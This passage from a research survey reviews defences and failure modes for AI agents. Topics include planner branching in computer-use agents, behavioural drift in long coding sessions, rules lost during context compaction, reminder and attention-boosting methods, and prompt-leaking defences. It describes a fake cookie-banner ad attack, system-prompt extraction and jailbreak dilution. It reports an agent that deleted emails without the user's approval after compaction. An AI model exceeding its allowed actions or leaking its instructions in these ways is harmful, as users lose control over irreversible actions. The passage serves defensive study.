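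Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on CaMeL, give another reply in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They argue that a planner can write branches for most of what it might encounter. They tested this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where every click seems to depend on what the screen shows. Before an action, a quarantined model checks a condition, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

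They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure counts a task as a success if at least one of five attempts succeeded, across 109 tasks that the undefended agent had apparently completed. A single attempt succeeded only 28% of the time, which is closer to what a user would see without a reliable way to pick the best attempt.

This version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A similar version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it calls the planner again with the full history at every step. These figures apply only to computer use, where tasks involve many steps.

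Branches also give an attacker more ways to influence the agent. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement imitating a cookie banner could lead the agent to click through to the attacker's website. The click was already in the plan, so control-flow integrity held, and the false banner only determined when and where the agent clicked. Comparing the screen with the page's code stopped only some versions of this attack.

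Branching therefore works best for variations that a planner can foresee, like a cookie banner or a request for a reply. It helps much less with work like debugging, where an error message may point to a cause nobody anticipated. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, point out that a coding agent can't just discard error messages and test results, because acting on them is part of its job. They suggest that such feedback should lead only to changes its source is authorised to make. A test service could then report that a file's permissions caused a failure, but the agent would not change the permissions based on that report alone. They leave designing and testing such a system to future work.

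## Long coding sessions that change a model's behaviour, and a single reminder that restores it

A model's behaviour can also shift when nobody has planted anything in its context. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in long sessions with coding agents. One test question asked for the model's favourite programming language. With meaningless filler in its context, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it has no favourites in the way humans do. Thousands of steps into a real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant", although nothing in the session had told it to start expressing preferences.

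### Questions put to a copy of the conversation

The researchers collected 57 sessions from 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI for their own work, mostly programming with some writing. The session they studied most closely has 9,643 steps, where a step is one message from the user or the agent.

At set points in a coding session, the researchers copied the history so far, gave the copy to a model and asked it one of 25 questions about itself, such as whether it ever gets tired. The question and answer never entered the original session, so they couldn't affect later measurements. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0, for a personal claim with no hedging, to 3, for a cautious reply in the usual style of an AI assistant.

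Any long text might change a model's answers, so the same model also answered after filler of equal length, similar to the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a page. The drift gap is the difference between the two average scores:

$$\Delta(t, M) = \bar J_{\text{filler}}(t, M) - \bar J_{\text{session}}(t, M)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $t$ is the point in the session and $\bar J$ is the average score. Across five questions about coding and 12 points in the session, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real history, a drift gap of 0.83.

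The gap excludes the effect of the filler itself, which may be larger. Across the 57 sessions, the gap averaged 0.20 when the comparison was dummy Latin and 0.68 when it was an empty context. So roughly half a point of the change from a fresh chat seems to come from having a lot of text in the context, whatever that text is.

### Which models shifted

In the main comparison, the researchers gave 23 models from ten organisations the same session, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, which was tested at only one point. Of the 22 models tested on simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 showed no gap on them, so the session had not simply made answers worse in general.

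A small gap can reflect a low score after filler rather than a stable model. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so its score had little room to fall. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of stability, with scores of 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the session.

The session came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the other 22 models were continuing another model's conversation. That could happen if a developer switched models halfway through a job, but most sessions don't run that way.

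### An early shift that summarising does not undo

To find out when the shift begins, Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at closely spaced points early in the session. The table shows some of the drift gaps. Most have a margin of error of about 0.4, though it is smaller for Opus 4.1.

| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
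| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Three of the models had shifted by step 25 and changed little after that. Across all 57 sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was 0.04 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. If the cause were a gradual loss of attention to the system prompt, the gap should have grown.

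However, the design made growth hard to detect. In most of these tests the model read a fixed length of history, so an excerpt from late in the session was no longer than one from the middle. When the researchers used the complete history, the change from start to end was 0.01 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.18), which rules out a large build-up but not a modest one.

Shuffling the session history, or replacing it with the history of an unrelated session, gave scores within 0.02 of those from the real history on average. The models seem to have responded to the kind of text in the history rather than to the particular events it recorded.

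Coding tools replace a history that has grown too long with a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction did not reliably reset the model's behaviour, even though it removes most of the earlier conversation. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.02.

Compaction could still have reset the behaviour briefly without the researchers noticing. In the closely studied session, they took the second copy 100 steps after each compaction. Three of the four Claude models had originally shifted within 25 steps, so a reset model could have shifted again by then.

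### How much depends on the judge and the model

The average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.17 when Sonnet 4.6, the main judge, scored the answers. That was the highest result from the five judges Ding and colleagues used, and the lowest was −0.12. When they combined the scores of Sonnet 4.6 and a GPT judge, the gap fell to 0.025, with an interval that includes zero.

This mostly casts doubt on small gaps like that of Sonnet 5, the model behind these figures. In a recheck of Haiku 4.5 with 250 answers, the gap was 0.90 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 0.82 with GPT-5. The open model Qwen3-32B, scored by a judge from neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.47 and shifted in all 57 sessions.

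The researchers also tested newer models on ten of the sessions, in July and again in September 2026.

| Model | Tested | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 1.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0.01 |

Opus 5 shifted more than any other model in the study, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, hardly shifted at all, so newer models are not consistently more stable. Yet Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the four Claude models in the Gray Swan figures, so this kind of drift is a poor guide to how well a model resists planted instructions.

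### An anchor of about 78 tokens

Ding and colleagues then tried a simple form of prompt anchoring, inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens between the history and the question. A user message first reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the model acknowledges this. The user then asks for a list of files, and the model replies with only a command. On Sonnet 5, this exchange raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, out of a maximum of 3.

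The anchor did more than restore the earlier behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.00 with it, compared with 1.47 after filler. Opus 4.1 scored 2.77, compared with 0.88 after filler, even though the session had not shifted it.

The test also favours the anchor. The reminder states that the model has no preferences, the next question asks for a preference, and the judge gives full marks for denying one. A model could score well just by repeating the reminder.

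When tested separately, each half mainly fixed the behaviour it addressed, which fits this reading. The reminder alone brought the answers about the model close to 3, but only about 30% of replies to a separate request for a single line of code followed the required format. The demonstration alone brought that figure to about 95% but left the answers about the model unchanged.

To find out how much any such exchange would help, the researchers inserted placebo exchanges with the same format but unrelated content. They also tried putting the anchor's instruction both before the history and just before the question, which resembles the sandwiching that developers use against attackers. The table shows average scores for Sonnet 5 across ten sessions.

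| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Instruction stated twice | 2.99 |

The placebos account for a good part of the improvement. Ding and colleagues report that the anchor has an advantage of 0.91 over the unit conversions, but its advantage over the best placebo is 0.75. The anchor also did slightly worse than plain repetition, though it is more practical because it needs only one insertion and no access to the start of the context.

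The reminder's effect also lasted. Sonnet 4.5's score did not fall over 20 further exchanges, and Sonnet 5's was still near the maximum about 100 messages later. A reminder of the session's original goal had a much smaller effect, which faded. The reminder's content therefore mattered a great deal, at least for these questions.

The anchor's position made a smaller difference. On four Claude models, placing the anchor in a recent user message scored 0.15 to 0.43 higher than placing the same content in the system prompt.

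### Format tasks, where the placebo did just as well

A fairer test of the anchor uses tasks it doesn't cover. The researchers asked Sonnet 5 for output in four strict formats, such as a table with exact columns or a list of words in reverse order, and a program checked the results.

| Inserted text | Passed, overall | Passed, right after insertion | Passed, about 100 messages later |
|---|---|---|---|
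| None | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Anchor | 90.2% | 95.0% | 85.4% |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 89.4% | 97.1% | 81.7% |

Here the anchor beat an exchange about converting units by only 0.8 percentage points, well within the margin of error, and both effects had mostly faded after 100 messages. Ding and colleagues conclude that any fresh, well-formatted exchange can act as a general reset for this kind of task.

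It is less clear that there was any drift to reset, because the experiment had no filler condition and so can't show that the session caused the failures. Nearly all of the failures were correct answers that the model had wrapped in code-block markers. The researchers had also dropped five of their nine candidate formats because the model did too well on them. In an earlier attempt with more emphatic instructions, the model passed all 900 times.

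A clearer problem appeared in a test that compared the session with filler. When asked for one line of code with no explanation, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13.8 times as much after the session as after filler. Its responses to requests for a one-word answer or an exact piece of JSON were unaffected. Models from other companies that did not share Claude's manner did not write longer responses after the session. Earlier text therefore weakened a current instruction in some models, but only when the instruction left room for interpretation.

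### When the history helps

The history that changes a model's manner also contains information about the work. Ding and colleagues cut one session at 25 points where the agent's next step was a tool call, and asked three models to continue. They compared the real history with an equally long one from a GPT model working on something else. With the real history, the models' tool calls were closer to the agent's actual next step, and the difference was statistically significant for all three.

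Many replies contained no usable tool call, and the main analysis dropped them. When the researchers counted them as failures, the advantage shrank and stayed significant only for Kimi K2.6. On Sonnet 4.6, almost all the gain came from points where the preceding work was the same type as the next step.

These results show a drawback of clearing the history to restore a model's manner, because the agent would also lose what it had learned about the job. They don't show that drift itself is useful, since the two histories differed in task as well as manner.

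### A change of manner is not a lost instruction

Nobody in these sessions had instructed the model to deny having preferences, so when it named Python, it departed from a default it had learned in training rather than from an instruction. Ding and colleagues say their scores should not be used to certify a model's alignment or to rank models by safety.

Experiments with explicit rules are closer to the email assistant's problem. *SEQUOR* (2026) is a benchmark for following instructions over many turns. In its 50-turn conversations, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns, even when there was only one instruction to follow.

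Compaction can delete rules, so it affects them quite differently from manner. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but to do nothing until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 when the user told it to continue but had not approved any deletions.

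The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 where the rule was gone. Restating the rule in the first message after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the agent still sometimes deleted emails when it had just read the rule.

Stronger models also lose rules this way. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Once a summary leaves out a rule, nothing restores it in the next one. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

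They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the next summary lost 19% of the users' instructions. It lost only 6% of instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a project's purpose from its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch this folder" may exist only in the conversation.

Agents can also lose their plans after compaction. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, reran a session in which an agent had settled on a solution but not started building it. The agent kept to the plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but less often with it. Their method, which preserves the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, kept the agent to its plan about twice as often as the default summary did. This is a single case, and the agent had stated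 its decision only in its private reasoning, which the default summariser does not receive.

For Priya, it therefore matters where a rule is stored. The coding tool that Salle and colleagues used keeps the system prompt when it replaces the rest of the context with a summary, so a developer's ban on sending email would stay in place. Priya's request to delete nothing without asking could be left out of the summary.

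To remedy this, Wang and colleagues tested having a small model read each user message and copy any standing rules to a separate list, which the application adds after every summary. Ordinary summaries had kept 17% of the rules on average, while the list kept 90% to 95%. The small model reads only user messages, so instructions planted in a tool result should not reach the list, though instructions in an email that Priya pasted into her message might.

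## Scheduled reminders and stronger attention to the system prompt

A separate list of rules keeps Priya's instructions in the context, but a model may still follow them less as the conversation grows. The application can repeat the instructions periodically. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also increase its attention to the instructions. Research on both methods began with models that are now several years old.

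### Eight rounds of conversation with Llama 2

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues (a different Li from the one behind the Nadal experiment) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to always reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. After eight rounds, the researchers went back through the conversation and, at each round, replaced the message sent to the copy being tested with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program then scored the new answer. For the French instruction, it estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

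The experiment consisted of 200 conversations between two copies of a model, with their system prompts paired at random from a set of 100. Over eight rounds, Llama-2-70B followed its own system prompt less and less. It also gradually began following the other copy's prompt, which it had never been shown and apparently picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 held up better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%.

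To look for a cause, they measured the share of attention that one head in the smaller Llama-2-7B gave to the system prompt. This share stayed roughly level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply from one round to the next. If attention were spread evenly over the growing context, the share would fall steadily with every token. In a simplified mathematical model, the language model's own text stays close to the system prompt in its internal representation, while a user's text brings in unrelated material. Attention to the system prompt and adherence to it fell together, which makes a causal link plausible but doesn't prove it.

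### Split-softmax

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention directly and needs no training. Let $\pi$ be the total weight that a head gives to the system prompt when it processes token $i$. The method replaces each weight $a_{ij}$ with

$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,a_{ij} & \text{if token } j \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,a_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

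The developer chooses $k$ between 0 and 1. At $k=1$ nothing changes, and smaller values give the system prompt more weight. Suppose the system prompt's share of attention falls from 16% early in a conversation to 4% later. With $k=0.5$, the method takes the square root of each share, so they become 40% and 20%. The system prompt's share is now larger throughout, and it falls by half instead of by three quarters.

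Giving the system prompt more attention leaves less for everything else in the context, including the user's question. In the later round, that remaining share drops from 96% to 80%. Stronger settings lowered Llama-2-70B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore compared split-softmax with other methods at settings that lowered the MMLU score by about the same amount. Split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, though at one matched setting it did better in the early rounds but worse in the later ones. Repetition uses up space in the context, but unlike split-softmax, it works on models whose internals the developer can't access.

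This comparison used only five system prompts, one from each category. Split-softmax applies the same rule in every head, unlike the attention gates in Heads of Security, where each head learns its own settings.

### Reminders in 1,200 conversations

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on much newer models. The study used models that play students, which researchers use to try out teaching software. The system prompt described a student with frequent or occasional ADHD symptoms, and the model, as that student, talked about the school day with a friend played by another model. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each side.

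GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student, and all four also served as judges. After every four turns, the judges rated those turns on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, each from 0 to 3, without seeing the student's instructions. The score was the average of the judges' totals, which could range from 0 to 54. The experiment included 25 conversations for each combination of student model, symptom strength (two levels) and condition (six), for a total of 1,200.

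| What the model received | When | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| The whole persona again | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| The whole persona again | When drift was detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When drift was detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
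| Correction for the observed fault | When drift was detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All five interventions slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages measure how fast the score fell from the second check onwards, because no intervention could have an effect before then. The score had already dropped by that point, so the best method reduced the decline over the whole conversation by less than 87%. The median fall from first to last check was 21.0 points with no intervention and 6.9 with tailored corrections, about two thirds less.

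The short reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt but did not describe the persona again. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder when Leins and colleagues combined all the results, but the difference was not statistically significant for either level of symptom severity alone. For the student with milder symptoms, the short reminder was not statistically significantly better than no reminder.

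Waiting for drift before sending a message did not slow the overall decline any more than a fixed schedule did. On the fixed schedule, the model received a message after the second, fourth and sixth checks. In the other conditions, it received one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value, which led to more messages, with a median of four repetitions or five short reminders per conversation. One likely reason waiting did not help is that a detector can respond only after the fault has appeared. A better threshold might still avoid some unnecessary messages.

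The effects were also brief. On average, the score rose by 0.8 points between two checks if the persona was repeated between them, and fell by 5.2 if it was not. The second figure includes the steep early fall, so it exaggerates the contrast. The effects may have been brief largely because the software removed each message after a single reply. The single exchange that Ding and colleagues inserted into coding sessions stayed in the context, and its effect on answers about the model lasted much longer.

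An extra model wrote the tailored corrections. It received the persona, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its first one, then wrote two to four sentences on what to change, such as showing more restlessness in the present situation. The corrections and the score were based on the same 18 symptoms, so the student may have shown those symptoms without otherwise staying in character. The extra model and the recent messages may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of the tailored content.

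The judges agreed closely with one another, but no human rated the conversations. Some of the fall may not be due to forgetting, because the judges saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has already described losing a worksheet has little reason to mention it again.

### Whether drift levels off

Without reminders, the simulated students were still drifting at the last check. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report a different pattern, in which drift settles at a certain level and reminders lower that level. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B against GPT-4.1 as a reference. At each turn $t$, both models read the same history, and the researchers compared their probabilities for what comes next:

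$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the tested model's probability for a continuation $y$ and $p_t(y)$ is GPT-4.1's. The divergence $D_t$ is zero if the two agree exactly.

In one setting, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal such as exchanging a keyboard. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. A judge's rating of how well the customers kept to their goals and profiles rose by 16% to 27%.

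To estimate the level at which drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

If $b$ is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above $-a/b$ and rise when it is below. Reminders lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model. For the 70B model it rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although the researchers describe a consistent downward shift.

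The negative slope is weaker evidence than it looks. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and $b$ would be about −1, which is close to several of the estimates. The estimates still suggest that drift wasn't growing quickly, but a handful of turns can't rule out slow growth.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Leins and colleagues compared each student with its own earlier behaviour, while Dongre and colleagues compared two models that had read the same history and so would miss any change that affected both equally. The shop assistant's questions about an order in Dongre and colleagues' study may also keep reminding the customer of the goal, whereas the friend in Leins and colleagues' study never restated the student's symptoms.

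Drift also does not always level off within a few turns, as the long decline in *SEQUOR* shows. Models in that benchmark performed worse when constraints arrived one after another, as they do when a user adds standing rules during a working day, than when they arrived all at once.

### Extra attention in small models

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the attention explanation by intervening in the model. The first step was to give a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same text. Any remaining difference between the hidden states must then come from the prompts. After $t$ tokens of shared text, the difference had shrunk roughly as

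$$\delta(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the deeper layers of trained models. At 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference. The models had between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Xiang then added a boost to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens:

$$s\,\log\frac{q+1}{P}$$

Here $P$ is the length of the prompt, $q$ is the position of the token attending to it, and $s$ sets the strength. For a 30-token prompt and a token around position 3,000, full strength ($s=1$) multiplies the prompt's weight by about 100 and half strength ($s=0.5$) by about 10, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

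On the smallest trained model, boosting at full strength lowered $\alpha$ from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last layer measured, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. Half strength lowered $\alpha$ to 0.48 and raised perplexity by only 2.6%. As a control, Xiang boosted an equally long stretch of the shared text, and at full strength this lowered $\alpha$ only to 0.53. So the shrinking share of attention seems to cause much of the forgetting, at least in this model.

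The boost also made the models follow the system prompt more often. When told to answer only in French, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote entirely in French in 31% of long answers without the boost and 94% with it at half strength. The 1.5-billion version improved from 84% to between 94% and 100%. On the larger model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text but had the same average strength, so exactly how the boost varies over the text doesn't seem to matter.

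Results were less clear in eight-turn conversations with questions in English. With no boost, the larger model stayed in French throughout 78% of the conversations. Depending on the boost's strength, the figure was 84% or 91% with the growing boost and 84% or 88% with the constant one. With 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be due to chance.

As a side effect, extra attention to the system prompt made the larger model more likely to write about the instruction itself in long single answers. The share of answers that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, although much of this was filler after the story had ended.

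Xiang also found that attention weights are a poor guide to how much a prompt still matters. Trained models put a lot of weight on the first token, which carries little information about the prompt's content. This weakens Li and colleagues' original argument, which relied on the system prompt's share of attention, although the boost experiments support the same general explanation.

### AREA and leaked system prompts

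Attention can also shift away from an instruction within a single exchange. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users could make applications reveal their system prompts, using 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms. Depending on the platform, between 81% and 94% of the applications leaked their prompts, and a few of the leaked prompts contained passwords or access keys. About 52% of the applications that leaked had an instruction against revealing the prompt.

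In three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers compared how much attention went to such an instruction and to the attacker's message. The instruction's share tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, even at the first token of the answer. They call this "attention drift", although it requires an attacker and can happen without a long history. One cause they identify is the exponential in the attention formula, which turns slightly higher scores for the attacker's text into a much larger share of the weight.

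The defence AREA (short for attention re-anchoring) puts a soft prompt directly after the protective instruction. A soft prompt is a series of learned lists of numbers that take the place of tokens but don't correspond to particular words. Training adjusts only these numbers, not the model itself. It rewards the model for attending to the instruction and giving the prescribed refusal when someone attacks, while keeping answers to harmless questions close to the original ones.

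On Llama-3.1-8B, the leakage score, which runs from 1 to 10, was 6.1 with a protective instruction alone and 1.4 with AREA. The usefulness of ordinary answers fell from 7.6 to 7.1 on a similar scale. Two earlier defences that replace the whole system prompt with learned numbers leaked slightly less, both scoring 1.1, but their usefulness scores were 5.3 and 4.4. Because AREA's training also rewards the refusal itself, these results don't show how much of the protection comes from attention.

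Yang and colleagues also tested AREA in three agents with longer conversations, after converting the soft prompt into ordinary tokens. AREA kept leakage low no matter which turn contained the attack.

AREA did worse in the most severe adaptive test, which selected the best attacks by comparing the output with the real system prompt. The answers became much closer in meaning to the hidden prompt, mostly by paraphrasing it. A real attacker can't make that comparison, but anyone who puts a password in a system prompt should still assume that someone may extract it.

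### Distance between the system prompt and an attack

A system prompt can also ask a model to refuse harmful requests. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested how well this works when other text comes between the system prompt and a jailbreak attempt. They used passages from public-domain books as filler, so none of it contradicted the safety instructions. When the context was short, the system prompt protected the model about as well as methods that change its internal processing. The protection weakened as the filler grew, and eventually the model did worse than with the same filler and no safety prompt.

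A distant instruction might understandably lose its effect, but it's unclear why it would do harm. The main results come from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, so the pattern may differ in larger ones. Safety prompts also gave little protection against attackers who built up to a harmful request over several turns.

Lowet and Kurzeja had more success with small add-ons to the model, trained on examples of ethical behaviour. These act on every token and kept protecting the model as the filler grew. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

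However, acting on every token doesn't always prevent drift. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards a chosen concept at every token, but its effect still weakened over ten turns of conversation. Training on long contexts reduced the problem. Distance from an instruction can't fully explain the weakening, because the steering is applied directly at each token. Earlier replies or the length of the context must also contribute.

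### Whether this applies to security rules

Most of the reminder experiments tested a persona or a goal, and Dongre and colleagues leave safety-critical settings to future work. There is some direct evidence that reminders also help models follow rules, since unapproved deletions became less common when the ban on them was restated after compaction. The size of the benefit is much harder to generalize from one kind of instruction to another.

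A model's own replies partly reinforce an instruction about language, since several replies in French make the next one likely to be French too. Xiang found that the prompt's language was still recognisable from the generated text after 512 tokens, when its wording and details no longer were. Priya's email summaries would look much the same with or without a ban on sending, so they do little to reinforce the ban. It might therefore lose influence faster than an instruction about language, though these experiments don't compare the two.

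A ban is also rarely related to the current topic, so an application that passes on only the earlier turns that seem relevant may leave it out. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that retrieves earlier turns but stores lasting instructions separately. Without the separate store, the system's score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95.

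Partial success is less useful for a security rule than for a simulated student. A student who keeps most of the assigned symptoms may still be useful, but a confidential email sent without approval can't be taken back. We can infer little about how often that would happen from an average decline that is 35% slower. The tailored corrections would be hard to use here because the monitoring model corrects a fault only after it detects one, when the email has already been sent.

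The application sees each call to the mail program before it runs, so it could restate a ban on sending at that moment, which would be better than repeating it on a schedule. It could just as easily pause the call and ask Priya, as a CaMeL policy would, and that works even if the model no longer follows the ban. Reminders are more valuable for rules that software can't easily check, such as leaving confidential details out of a summary.

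Even then, models may not give a late reminder the same authority as the system prompt, since the role probes suggest that they recognise system text largely by its position at the start. In the student experiment, the reminders were user messages that began with "System:", which planted text could imitate. As with sandwiching, more attention to a rule doesn't help when the attacker asks for something the rule doesn't forbid.
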